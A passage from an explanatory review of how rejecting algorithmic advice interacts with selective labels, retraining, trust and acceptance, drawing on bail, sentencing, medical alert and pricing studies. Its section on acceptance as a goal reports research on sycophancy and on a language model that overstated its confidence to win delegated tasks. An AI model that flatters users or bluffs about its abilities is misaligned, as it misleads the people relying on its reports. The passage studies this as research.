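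Reputation can have the same effect. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who know that an algorithm forecasts better than they do. If skilled workers sometimes have good reason to overrule it, always following it suggests a lack of skill. Less skilled workers therefore sometimes override it to protect their reputations, though they know its forecast is probably better. Researchers who see only the decisions could easily misread the reasons for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) classed every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion and found a rate of about 45% both among the general public and at the US Military Academy at West Point. It didn't measure trust before and after, and recommends that future studies do.

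## How rejection changes the system and the views of other users

A doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis alert may never learn that it was right. The people who maintain the alert system may never learn this either, and they need that information to measure and improve the system. Her rejection can therefore make the system worse, or stop it from getting better, even if her own opinion of it stays the same. Her rejection can also change how colleagues who hear about it view the system.

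### What the records leave out

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a system, such as whether a patient had sepsis. Labels are selective when people's decisions determine which cases have one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

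D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a student advising a company that made small loans. The company recorded repayments only for loans its officers had approved, so he could check the AI's judgment when it would have refused a loan an officer approved, but not when it would have approved a loan an officer refused.

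The more of an AI's advice people reject, the harder it is to tell how good the advice was. Suppose an AI recommends approving 60 loan applicants, and officers lend to 40 of them, of whom 36 repay. Any number of the other 20 might have repaid, so between 36 and 56 of the AI's 60 choices were good, or 60% to 93%. If the officers had lent to only ten and nine had repaid, the range would be 15% to 98%. The recorded repayment rate is 90% in both cases, but in the second the AI could be excellent or terrible. A manager trying to persuade the officers to trust it would have almost no evidence to offer.

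Missing labels can do more harm when developers retrain a system on the cases that have labels. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients who have no fever, 40 of whom have sepsis. The doctors doubt these alerts and test only the 10 patients who look sickest, 8 of whom have sepsis. The retrained system's predictions for similar patients will depend on which records the developers use.

| Records used for retraining | Apparent share with sepsis |
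|---|---|
| All 100 patients, if doctors had tested everyone | 40% |
| Only the ten patients whom doctors tested | 80% |
| All 100 patients, counting the untested as healthy | 8% |

If the developers use only the tested patients, the system will overestimate the risk for people without a fever and raise more false alarms. This is partly because the doctors were good at choosing whom to test. If they had picked ten patients at random, about four would have had sepsis and the estimate would have been roughly right. If the developers instead count the untested patients as healthy, the system may stop flagging people without a fever altogether, although 32 of the untested patients had sepsis. Either way, the doctors will have better reasons to distrust the system than before.

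Rejection also reduces the amount of data. With 500 randomly chosen test results, developers could estimate that 40% with a standard error of about two percentage points, but with 50 the standard error would be about seven. They still have their old data, so a shortage of new results mostly slows improvement. The system gets worse only if patients or treatments change and it isn't updated to match.

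Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on accepted cases can go badly wrong. Their example is easiest to picture as lending. One group makes up 90% of applicants and another makes up 10%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single setting, which can't go below zero. Raising it increases the small group's scores and lowers the large group's by the same amount. With data on everyone, training would put the setting at zero and treat the groups alike. But at any setting above zero, the system accepts only the small group. They all repay, so retraining raises the setting to its maximum. If that is 3, the model gives the small group a 95% chance of repaying and the large group 5%.

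This is a worst case, because the single setting forces the model to mark one group down whenever it marks the other up. A model that scored the groups separately would just learn nothing new about the group it rejected. Developers also know something about rejected applicants, such as their incomes. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training the model for the worst case within it. They prove a limit on how far one round of this training can differ from training on complete data. The limit is proportional to the share of cases rejected multiplied by the average width of the range. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training with every outcome.

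People an AI system wrongly rejects may come to distrust AI too. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) point out that someone a system labels untrustworthy gets little chance to prove it wrong. Officials who already believe that many benefit claimants are cheats may even take a high refusal rate as a sign that the system works. Knowles and colleagues offer this as a theory of public distrust, and it concerns people AI judges rather than people who use its advice.

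Users can also disappear from the data by leaving. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes speech recognition that works less well for non-native speakers. If they stop using it, the company collects speech only from native speakers, and the next version may be even worse for non-native speakers. This would be a downward spiral, because each departure worsens the product for the people most likely to leave next.

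The company might not notice. If the software recognises 95% of words from 900 native speakers and 75% from 100 non-native speakers, its average accuracy per user is 93%. If half of the non-native speakers then leave and accuracy for the other half drops to 70%, the average rises to 93.7%, even though the software has not improved for anyone.

### When overrides improve the system

Rejected advice can also be good training data. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, and argues that these overrides should not be treated as failures. A clinician who reads a recommendation, thinks about the patient and does something else has recorded an expert's preference for one action over another. Chatbot developers already train their models on such preferences by having people choose the better of two answers.

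In the emergency department in Seoul, nearly all of the overrides were appropriate. A system trained on them would stop producing most of its useless alerts, and doctors would have more reason to read the rest, so rejection would eventually raise acceptance. But the doctors also overrode more than half of the correct alerts, so the same training could remove many useful ones.

A doctor's override is a correction only if she has judged the advice. If she closed the alert without reading it, a developer could easily mistake the override for an expert's opinion of the advice.

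*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that when experts consistently make the same decision in similar cases, developers can use that decision in place of the missing outcome, as long as the consistency comes from expertise. But if doctors all ignore an alert out of habit, training on their decisions would build their distrust into the system.

A hospital could instead ask experts to review the cases later. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It compares predictions with the real outcome where that is certain, and otherwise with experts' guesses about what would have happened. The guesses are imperfect, but they are judgments about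 the patient's outcome, which an override is not.

### Users who tell the system less

A user of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, can withhold information about what she wants. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who decide how much to tell it. Their tastes vary around an average, which we can set at 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The AI has learned this distribution but doesn't know what any particular user wants. She can send it a description, s, whose random error has variance v. The AI then produces

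output = s/(1 + v)

A vague description has a large v, so it leaves the output close to the average taste. A precise one has a small v but takes more effort, which the model sets at ½ ln(1 + 1/v) multiplied by a cost that is 1 here. Her total loss is this effort plus the expected squared difference between what she wanted and what she got. For a user who wants 2, the possibilities include:

| Description | Average output | Squared error | Effort | Total loss |
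|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Vague (v = 1) | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| Precise (v = 0.25) | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

If doing the work herself would take 1.4 units of effort, the AI is worth using only if she describes precisely what she wants. Castro and colleagues find that people with common tastes accept the AI's default output, people with less common tastes describe what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves.

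Users in this model know exactly how the AI will respond, and they say little because explaining takes effort, not because they distrust it. To get a loop between trust and input, we would have to add mistaken beliefs. A user who wrongly thought the AI ignored details might give it none, get 0 when she wanted 2, and take the bad result as proof that she was right. Her trust would then stay low, but it need not keep falling, because she already gives the AI no details, so its output can't get worse for her.

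Castro and colleagues find a different spiral, in which developers train each new version of the AI on what people produced with the last one. Those outputs are closer to the average than people's real tastes are, so variety shrinks. In the simulations, nearly all the variety disappears when everyone has to use the AI and explaining their tastes to it takes enough effort.

If people can refuse to use the AI, its output can't keep getting blander, because those with unusual tastes respond by going back to working by hand. Their work enters the training data, the AI's output becomes more varied again, people return to it, and the cycle can restart. Refusal improves the AI in this model because people who refuse it still produce work that it can learn from. People who give up on speech recognition, by contrast, stop supplying the speech it needs for training.

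### When acceptance is the goal

A company that sees users ignoring its recommendations might train its system to get more of them accepted. But people accept advice for reasons other than its quality, and they most easily accept advice that matches what they already believe.

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments for each of 100 patients. Her first choice is right for 65 of them, and an AI system's is right for 80. They agree on 65 patients and are both right for 55 of these. They disagree on the other 35, and the system is right for 25 of those. She accepts the system's advice whenever they agree. When they disagree, she follows it for 14 of the 35 patients and is no better than chance at telling when it is right.

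| | Advice based on what is best for the patient | Advice that repeats the doctor's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 79 | 100 |
| Right decisions | 71 | 65 |

Training the system to repeat her opinion would raise acceptance by 21 points but leave her patients no better off than if she had no system. The company would also record no further disagreements, the cases that could show whose judgment was better.

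AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear. A chatbot can often do this easily, because people reveal the answer they favour in how they ask the question. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the standard practice of training on human feedback can make models sycophantic, manipulative and deceptive.

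An AI agent can also win acceptance by overstating its confidence. Arghal and colleagues analyse a game in which an agent earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and learns how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

Completely honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without damaging its reputation. Reporting low confidence can also protect the agent, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Rejection can therefore preserve an undeserved good reputation as well as a bad one.

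When Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and its true chances of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, when they simply asked for its confidence, the model averaged 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19. Of the answers with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game but only 74% within it.

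These tests show that a model can exaggerate even when it has the correct information. They don't show that training a system to get its recommendations accepted would have the same effect, because the user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule and the model was responding to incentives described in its instructions.

Users can't fully protect themselves by becoming more sceptical. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with this amount of bluffing, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. She would still suffer about 71% of that loss if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because she could no longer tell clearly from its reports which tasks it could do. If she rejected more of its offers, she would avoid some failures but also turn down work that it would have done well.

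### What users learn from one another

Someone who has stopped using a system can still see how it performs for others. This should help her correct a mistaken opinion, but it could make her more pessimistic if she mostly sees failures.

Gao and Lee, in *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, had 24 engineering students forecast demand for a product 75 times. Each time, a student made a forecast, consulted one of two statistical models and then settled on a final forecast. One model was better when demand changed sharply and the other when it changed smoothly. Half of the students also saw, after each round, what the model chosen by another user had predicted. (The other user was a computer program that simply alternated between the models.)

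Students who saw this extra information moved less towards the forecasts of the models they consulted, mainly in the first half of the experiment, when demand was changing sharply. Gao and Lee think this happened because the information tended to show the models at their worst. Students picked the better model for the conditions about two-thirds of the time, so when the other user picked a different model, it was usually the worse one. The students said afterwards that these bad forecasts had made them more cautious, although they had also seen good ones.

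Neither accuracy nor trust ratings differed significantly between the two groups, so the results don't support the claim in Gao and Lee's summary that this caution made the final forecasts less accurate. But each group had only 12 students, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Final forecasts were 86% accurate on average, and would have reached 95% if students had always picked the better model and followed it completely.

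Gao and Lee warn that a single bad forecast could start a cycle of falling trust and reliance. In their experiment, however, students followed the models less without reporting less trust in them. The effect was also greatest early on, whereas in a downward spiral it should have grown over time.

Other people's rejections can make good advice wrong. A navigation app might send some drivers down a side road and keep the rest on the motorway so that traffic flows on both. If too many motorway drivers take the side road instead, the drivers it sent there get stuck. Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020), in *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*, simulated a simpler case with a bar that is comfortable for up to 60 people. Each evening, a system tells a random 60 out of 100 people to go and the other 40 to stay at home. Each person follows the advice with a probability equal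 to their trust in the system, and otherwise does the opposite. The bar gets too crowded only if enough people ignore the advice to stay at home.

Good advice raised a person's trust by a fixed amount, and bad advice lowered it by a fixed amount. When the two amounts were equal, everyone ended up trusting the system completely. When the decrease was at least 1.7 times the increase, this never happened within 5,000 evenings. When the decrease was twice the increase, average trust almost always stayed below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

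We can work out roughly where the change should come. On most evenings the bar has room to spare, so the 60 people whom the system sent there think it was right. The other 40 think it was wrong, because they could have gone. Average trust therefore rises only if

60 × gain > 40 × loss, or loss < 1.5 × gain

This fits the simulations, in which every run reached full trust when the loss was 1.4 times the gain, but only 60% did at 1.5 and 3% at 1.6. It also shows that trust stayed low in this model mostly because people judged errors harshly, not because other people rejected recommendations. Even if everyone obeyed, 60 people would not count as a crowd, and those at home would still blame the system.

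### Imitation, checking and the developer's response

Two models from 2026 simulate whole populations. Biswas simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between doing a task alone, accepting an AI's answer unchecked and checking the answer first. When people learned from one another's experiences, their opinions became more alike but average trust barely changed. For example, if two colleagues' trust in a system is 80 and 20, and each moves halfway towards the other, both end up at 50, which was already their average.

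Talking to colleagues therefore doesn't create a spiral by itself, but it lowers average trust if sceptics have more influence or people talk more about failures than successes. In a version where people adopted each other's opinions directly, average trust settled at 0.46 when the best-connected people started out sceptical and at 0.55 when they started out trusting.

Seeing colleagues accept answers without checking them had a larger effect. As this influence grew, the share of decisions in which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%, even though the AI had not improved.

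Over-reliance spread in these simulations because Biswas assumed that using AI without checking it becomes more attractive when others do it. The model doesn't assume the same about doing the task alone. On a ward where nurses see one another closing alerts, it might be more realistic to assume that rejecting AI becomes more attractive when others do it, and rejection could then spread in the same way. Biswas also tested making checking more attractive when others check, and nearly everyone checked when the influence was strong enough.

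Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, include developers, who can pay to make their AI safe or save money by making it unsafe. Users copy other users who do well. Trust here means checking less often, so it is a behaviour rather than an attitude as in Lee and See's definition. In the main example, a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its AI, pays 0.5 to make it safe and faces a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. Over ten rounds with the same user, the developer's average earnings per round are:

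| User | Safe AI | Unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses it, never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Checks every time, stops if it is unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never uses it | −0.5 | 0 |

Developers benefit from making AI systems safe only if users check them. When checking took little effort in the simulations, developers soon all made safe systems. When it took moderate effort, users and developers went through cycles in which users stopped checking, developers cut back on safety, and users started checking again. When checking took a lot of effort, most users first accepted the AI without checking. Developers took advantage of this, and users then permanently stopped using the AI.

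Over-reliance can also last. The whole population can settle into using unsafe AI if it is still better for users than no AI and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Widespread use of safe AI is stable if the penalty exceeds that cost.

Neither Biswas nor Bashir and colleagues fitted their models to records of real users, so the models show which outcomes are possible rather than which are likely. But the collapse in Bashir and colleagues' model shows how rejection can keep a system bad. Once nobody uses the AI, a developer who makes it safe loses 0.5 per round and gains nothing. Users are then right to stay away, and better information about the AI would only confirm their decision. Both sides would be better off with a safe system that people used, but the developer would have to take the loss of making it safe before any users came back.

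## Does acceptance spiral downward in repeated use?

Mathematical models show that a downward spiral can happen. To show that one has happened, researchers would need evidence that acceptance fell while the system's advice stayed equally good, and that people's earlier rejections caused the later ones. Several studies have found falling acceptance, but there is much less evidence about its cause.

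### Why a falling curve is not enough

Suppose a hospital introduces a sepsis alert in January, and doctors accept 50% of its recommendations. In December they accept 30%, although the hospital hasn't changed the alert. The doctors may have lost trust in it, or they may have become better at recognising sepsis themselves. It's also possible that their patients have changed, or that the hospital has too few beds for them to act on every warning.

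Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose an experiment that separates these causes. The hospital would randomly choose some doctors to have the alert all year and others never to have it. The rest would start or stop using it at staggered dates. Suppose doctors who first see the alert in December accept 45% of its recommendations. They haven't used it before, so the drop from 50% to 45% must have some other cause, such as the season. The further drop from 45% to 30% comes from having used the alert all year, an effect Wang and Baiocchi call habituation.

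Wang and Baiocchi apply this reasoning to patient outcomes rather than to acceptance. If an alert helps patients at first and then stops helping, doctors may have begun to ignore it or to follow it without thinking. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the doctors to find out which. A record of how often the doctors accepted the advice would also help.

Few experiments are designed to detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use it. A common design shows each person the advice for a random selection of cases. A doctor who sees an alert for half of her patients gains experience of it half as fast, and what she learns may affect how she treats the other half. The trial can therefore misestimate the effects of full-time use. In one trial with a single judge, researchers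 tested whether advice on earlier cases had affected the judge's decisions in later ones. They found no sign that it had, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Even a clear habituation effect wouldn't prove a spiral. Doctors who have used a bad alert for a year should accept less of its advice than newcomers do. The hot stove effect can also make average acceptance drift down without a spiral.

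To find out whether rejection itself affects later acceptance, the hospital would have to vary it. It could require a random half of its doctors to act on every alert for three months, then let all of its doctors decide for themselves. If the alert is good and rejection had been hiding this, the doctors who had to follow it should accept more of its advice afterwards. The other doctors' acceptance would stay low if the hospital is in a low-trust equilibrium and keep falling if it is in a downward spiral. If the alert is bad, the doctors who had to follow it would lose trust in it at least as quickly as the rest.

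### A pricing algorithm that lost users

One laboratory experiment kept the system the same. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people ran simulated shops in pairs. Both shops sold the same product to 60 computerised customers, who bought from the cheaper shop if its price was 4 or less. Participants played five games, with opponents redrawn for each. After every round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

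A hundred participants could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game. Another hundred could get price recommendations from the algorithm and override them in any round. The rest had no algorithm.

The algorithm starts at a price of 4, which earns the two shops the most if both charge it. If the other shop charges anything else, the algorithm drops its price to 1. It returns to 4 only after both shops have charged 1 in the same round. It learned this strategy before the experiment and did not change it during the experiment.

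People used the algorithm less as the games went on. In Normann and colleagues' fitted trend, the share who handed over their pricing fell about five percentage points per game, from 64% in the first to 44% in the fifth. Among people who could override the algorithm, the share who used it fell only about two points per game, from 87% to 79%.

Those who gave up full delegation seem to have made a mistake. Their average earnings per round, across all five games, were:

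| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the algorithm** | 120 | 57 |
| **Sets prices by hand** | 95 | 50 |

The algorithm's users earned more on average whatever the rival did. (People chose for themselves whether to use it, so part of the difference may reflect who they were.)

Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to rivals who undercut the algorithm. A rival who charges 3 while the algorithm charges 4 gets all 60 customers and earns 180, and the algorithm's user earns nothing. In the next round both charge 1 and earn 30 each. The algorithm then returns to 4, and the rival can undercut it again. Repeating this cycle earns the rival an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from charging 4 every time, and earns the algorithm's user an average of only 15.

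Rivals did this in 44 of the 127 games between a person and the algorithm. Users who faced it earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other games. Normann and colleagues think the undercutters cared more about beating their opponents than about making money, and that the users they undercut then stopped using the algorithm.

The feedback loop here works through the market. Each person who gives up the algorithm makes it less rewarding for everyone who still uses it. The table implies that a user can expect about 97 per round if 64% of rivals use the algorithm, but only about 85 if 44% do. This alone is no reason to stop using it, because someone setting prices by hand could expect only about 70 when 44% of rivals use the algorithm.

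The experiment provides little evidence about trust, because participants were asked about their trust in algorithms only at the end. A lack of information about the algorithm's performance is also unlikely to explain the decline. Everyone practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds, and those who could use it also saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment. All participants learned the prices and profits after each round.

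People who received recommendations often ignored them without giving up the algorithm. When it recommended a price of 1, they charged a higher price 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game. The algorithm keeps recommending 1 until both shops have charged it, so rejecting this unwelcome advice led to more of it. These runs of low recommendations lasted 1.9 rounds on average and up to 21. But the share of people using the algorithm fell more slowly in this group than under full delegation, where nobody could override the algorithm.

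### Trust ratings over several sessions

If a spiral works through trust, repeated trust ratings should reveal it. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (2025), Fer, Lafond and colleagues asked 53 volunteers to look for soldiers in 30 images per session, for five sessions with two days between them. For each image, volunteers decided whether it contained a soldier, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 four times per session.

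The volunteers got feedback the day after each session. One group learned how well they and the AI had done, and another saw six of the images with the correct answers and explanations of the AI's recommendations. A third group learned only how they ranked against other participants.

Fer and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the trust ratings from the second session onwards. One of the best models used 12 pieces of information and explained about 70% of the variation in those ratings. Removing the rating each person gave before seeing any images lowered that figure by 18 percentage points, while removing the running total of how often the person's final decisions had matched the AI's recommendations lowered it by only 1.2 points.

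If rejecting advice strongly reduced trust, we might expect that running total to matter more. But it is a crude measure of acceptance, because it includes images where the person and the AI agreed from the start. It also overlaps with other inputs to the model, such as the number of matches in the latest ten images. And a model can predict trust well without showing what causes it. Fer and colleagues don't report whether average trust rose or fell.

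The clearest result is that people who started out sceptical tended to stay sceptical. This pattern could come from a low-trust equilibrium or from lasting differences in temperament.

Trust may also change too rarely to spiral down smoothly. Biswas and colleagues found that people often don't change their rating of an AI's accuracy after seeing another result. On average, people moved their ratings about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, or about 95% as far when only the ratings that changed were counted. Leaving out unchanged ratings is bound to make people look more responsive, so the 95% figure doesn't show that they were nearly ideal learners. If trust does move in occasional jumps, a person could reject many recommendations in a row without trusting the system any less.

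Trust also doesn't have to keep falling when a system repeatedly makes mistakes. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people listen to songs they had already rated. Before each song, one of three recommendation systems predicted whether they would like it. The systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every ten songs.

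Participants trusted the more accurate systems more from the first rating, and their trust did not change significantly afterwards. Trust did not keep falling even for the system that was wrong four times out of five. But participants heard every song whatever the system predicted, so they could not miss the result by rejecting its advice.

### Judges who went back to their old ways

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. By default, judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to study what happened next.

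In the months after the change, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on Stevenson's study. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

Judges had never followed the scores closely. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the default of release without it about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial, including those who paid bail, rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

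If a Kentucky judge overruled a recommendation to release a defendant and set bail that he couldn't afford, the judge never learned whether the risk score had been right about him. That lack of feedback is one of the conditions for a downward spiral in acceptance.

But the judges may not have lost trust in the scores. They had set bail in their own way for years before the law changed, and may have returned to old habits as the new rule lost its novelty, which would explain why release rates moved back towards their earlier level. Some judges may also have been reacting to real problems, because Stevenson found that missed hearings and crime before trial increased along with releases. Court records contain judges' decisions but not their opinions of the scores, so they can't show which explanation is right.

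It would help to know whether the judges who overruled the scores most often at first also drifted furthest from them later. A spiral would produce this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that some judges may have disliked the scores from the beginning and later stopped hiding it.

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For some nonviolent offenders, a low score produced a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed 44% of these recommendations. The scores did influence judges, since offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret to mean that judges did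 not find the scores useful.

The judges may have been right. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. They also tried to build a better tool, but even under ideal conditions predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both tools could still separate many higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones, but it is unclear how much this added to what judges already knew.

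Judges also had goals that the score did not reflect. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's risk score, more than the nine points for having been incarcerated five or more times. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, so a judge could believe that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still keep him out of prison. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest other objectives.

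RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that when the score favoured release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, 22% followed it more than 70% of the time, and the other 63% fell in between. If courts had a sharp tipping point, most judges would end up following nearly all of the recommendations or nearly none. The figures are only mild evidence against a tipping point, because a judge in the middle might always follow the score for theft and never for assault.

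### People who keep accepting bad advice

Laboratory studies can produce the opposite problem at least as easily, with people continuing to accept answers from an unreliable system. Jones and colleagues had students discuss five questions with a chatbot, and in one version the students had been unsure about the fifth. Among those who never learned the correct answers, 90% accepted the chatbot's fifth answer when the chatbot had been right every time, and 89% did so when it had been wrong every time.

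Other students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four questions, the share who gave in when the always-wrong chatbot disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35%, a sensible response to seeing it fail each time. On the fifth question, 61% gave in despite those four failures, probably because they had less confidence in their own first answer.

Students had only five conversations with the chatbot and couldn't skip any, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when people stop using it. But someone who accepts most advice from the beginning, as many of these students did, will not get stuck in a low-trust equilibrium unless something first lowers their trust.

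The students' opinions also didn't match their behaviour. Among those who never learned the answers, students with the always-wrong chatbot thought it was wrong more often than students with the always-right one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), but both groups followed their chatbot equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have sensed that the chatbot was unreliable, but not strongly enough to act on it. In a case like this, the loop breaks at premise 4, because a lower opinion of the system doesn't lead to more rejection.

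Use can rise while average trust among users falls, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 employees use an AI assistant and rate their trust in it at 80 out of 100. Their employer then builds it into everyone's software, and 60 colleagues who rate their trust at 40 start using it too. Average trust among users falls from 80 to 56 because the new users trusted it less from the start. Someone who surveyed users before and after the change might wrongly conclude that people had lost trust in the assistant.

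Frequency of use and acceptance rate can also move in opposite directions. Suppose someone asks an AI ten questions a week and follows eight of its answers, an acceptance rate of 80%. If she later asks 100 questions a week and follows 40 answers, her rate has halved, but she sees the results of five times as much advice. Her evidence about the system is growing, which is the reverse of what premise 2 requires. Surveys and usage figures can therefore test for a loop only if they follow the same people over time and record what those people do with the advice.

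### Other reasons to reject advice

People may reject good advice because they can't work out how to use it. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from an earlier experiment in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen. Players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to workers and tried to finish a set of burger orders in as few steps as possible. Once they were used to a full kitchen, the chef left, and they had to play four rounds with a sous-chef and a server.

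Some players received an algorithm's tip to have the server cook two of the four burgers. Others received a tip from previous players to have the server cook only one. The algorithm's tip was better. In the last round, 19% of the players who received it found the best possible solution, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else. But only 24% to 48% of players adopted it, while 83% to 88% adopted the human tip.

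The algorithm's tip to have the server cook twice looked wrong because the server took 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef took eight. It also came without instructions for reorganising the rest of the work. One player tried it in the first round after the chef left, needed 41 steps, and never had the server cook twice again. That player finished each of the remaining rounds in 38 steps, four more than necessary. This fits the hot stove effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience with it, except that the tip was good and the player had carried it out badly.

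Another player did the reverse, ignoring the tip for two rounds and finishing both in 38 steps, then following it and finishing the last two in 34, the minimum. "But then I had trouble, so I tried it and came out ahead," the player wrote. Disappointing results without the tip led this player to try it, much as patients in Lin's study returned to the insulin algorithm after their own mistakes. Two players can't show which pattern is more common, but the second player's experience shows that rejection doesn't always lead to more rejection.

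In a follow-up study, Lee and Sinchaisri found that whether people intended to use a tip depended especially on whether it seemed counterintuitive, was hard to carry out, or had led to bad results. Difficulty in carrying out a tip can keep acceptance low even among people who believe the tip is good.

Fear of blame can also lead judges to override a low score they trust. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that it is worse for a judge to release someone who reoffends than to lock up someone who wouldn't have. But the same fear can make advice more welcome. Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended sentence. After courts adopted it, convicted rapists became five percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges something to point to if they were lenient and the offender committed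 another crime.

People may also know something the system doesn't, like the nurse who saw his patient's dialysis catheter, or they may be too busy to read the advice. Each of these explanations can account for the same low acceptance rate, but they lead to different predictions.

| Why people reject the advice | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| It is hard to carry out | Practice or clearer instructions raise acceptance, even if trust stays the same |
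| They have information that the system lacks | Their decisions turn out better than the advice they rejected |
| They fear blame | Acceptance rises when someone else shares the responsibility |
| They are too busy | Acceptance rises on quiet days |
| They have other goals | More accurate predictions make little difference |
| They have learned that the system is poor | People who had to follow the advice for a while later reject it just as often |
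| Rejection has hidden the system's successes | People who had to follow the advice for a while later accept more of it |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and any of them can start a loop. For example, the kitchen player gave up on the tip after one bad round because it was hard to carry out, and so never had a chance to see it work after that.

### Which links have researchers observed?

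The premises have uneven support. In Lee and See's review, the experiment that followed operators over time gives some support to premises 1 and 4, and premise 2 holds for many of Kentucky's bail decisions.

The weaker form of Premise 3, that distrust persists when people don't see every outcome, has good support. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust game, people stayed too suspicious when they didn't learn what every stranger had done. The stronger form, that rejecting advice lowers trust further, rests mostly on mathematical models and on experiments about how people remember outcomes they never saw.

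The studies of repeated use each lack something that a test of the whole loop would need.

| Study | Did acceptance fall? | Did people rate their trust repeatedly? | Did rejection hide how good the advice was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues, full delegation | Yes | No | Partly |
| Fer and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Cheung and colleagues | People couldn't reject the advice | Yes | No |
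| Jones and colleagues, with feedback | Yes, when the chatbot was often wrong | No, only at the end | No |
| Stevenson, Kentucky | Yes | No | Yes, if the defendant stayed in jail |
| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia | Apparently | No | Yes, while the offender was locked up |

None of these studies randomly varied whether people rejected advice, so none can show that earlier rejections caused later ones. The courts come closest to the conditions for a spiral, since acceptance seems to have fallen over several years and judges who overruled a score often couldn't find out whether it was right. But habit, different goals and the limited value of the scores explain the judges' behaviour at least as well. Researchers have seen people's trust stop changing for lack of evidence and have seen acceptance fall, but they have not yet observed one repeatedly causing the other in the same people.

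## Showing people how rejected advice would have turned out

If rejecting advice hides the evidence that it was good, the obvious remedy is to show people that evidence. Participants became more trusting when Fetchenhauer and Dunning told them about every stranger, including those they had turned down. Often nobody knows how a rejected AI recommendation would have turned out, so an organisation must first find out or estimate it.

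### Telling people the outcomes

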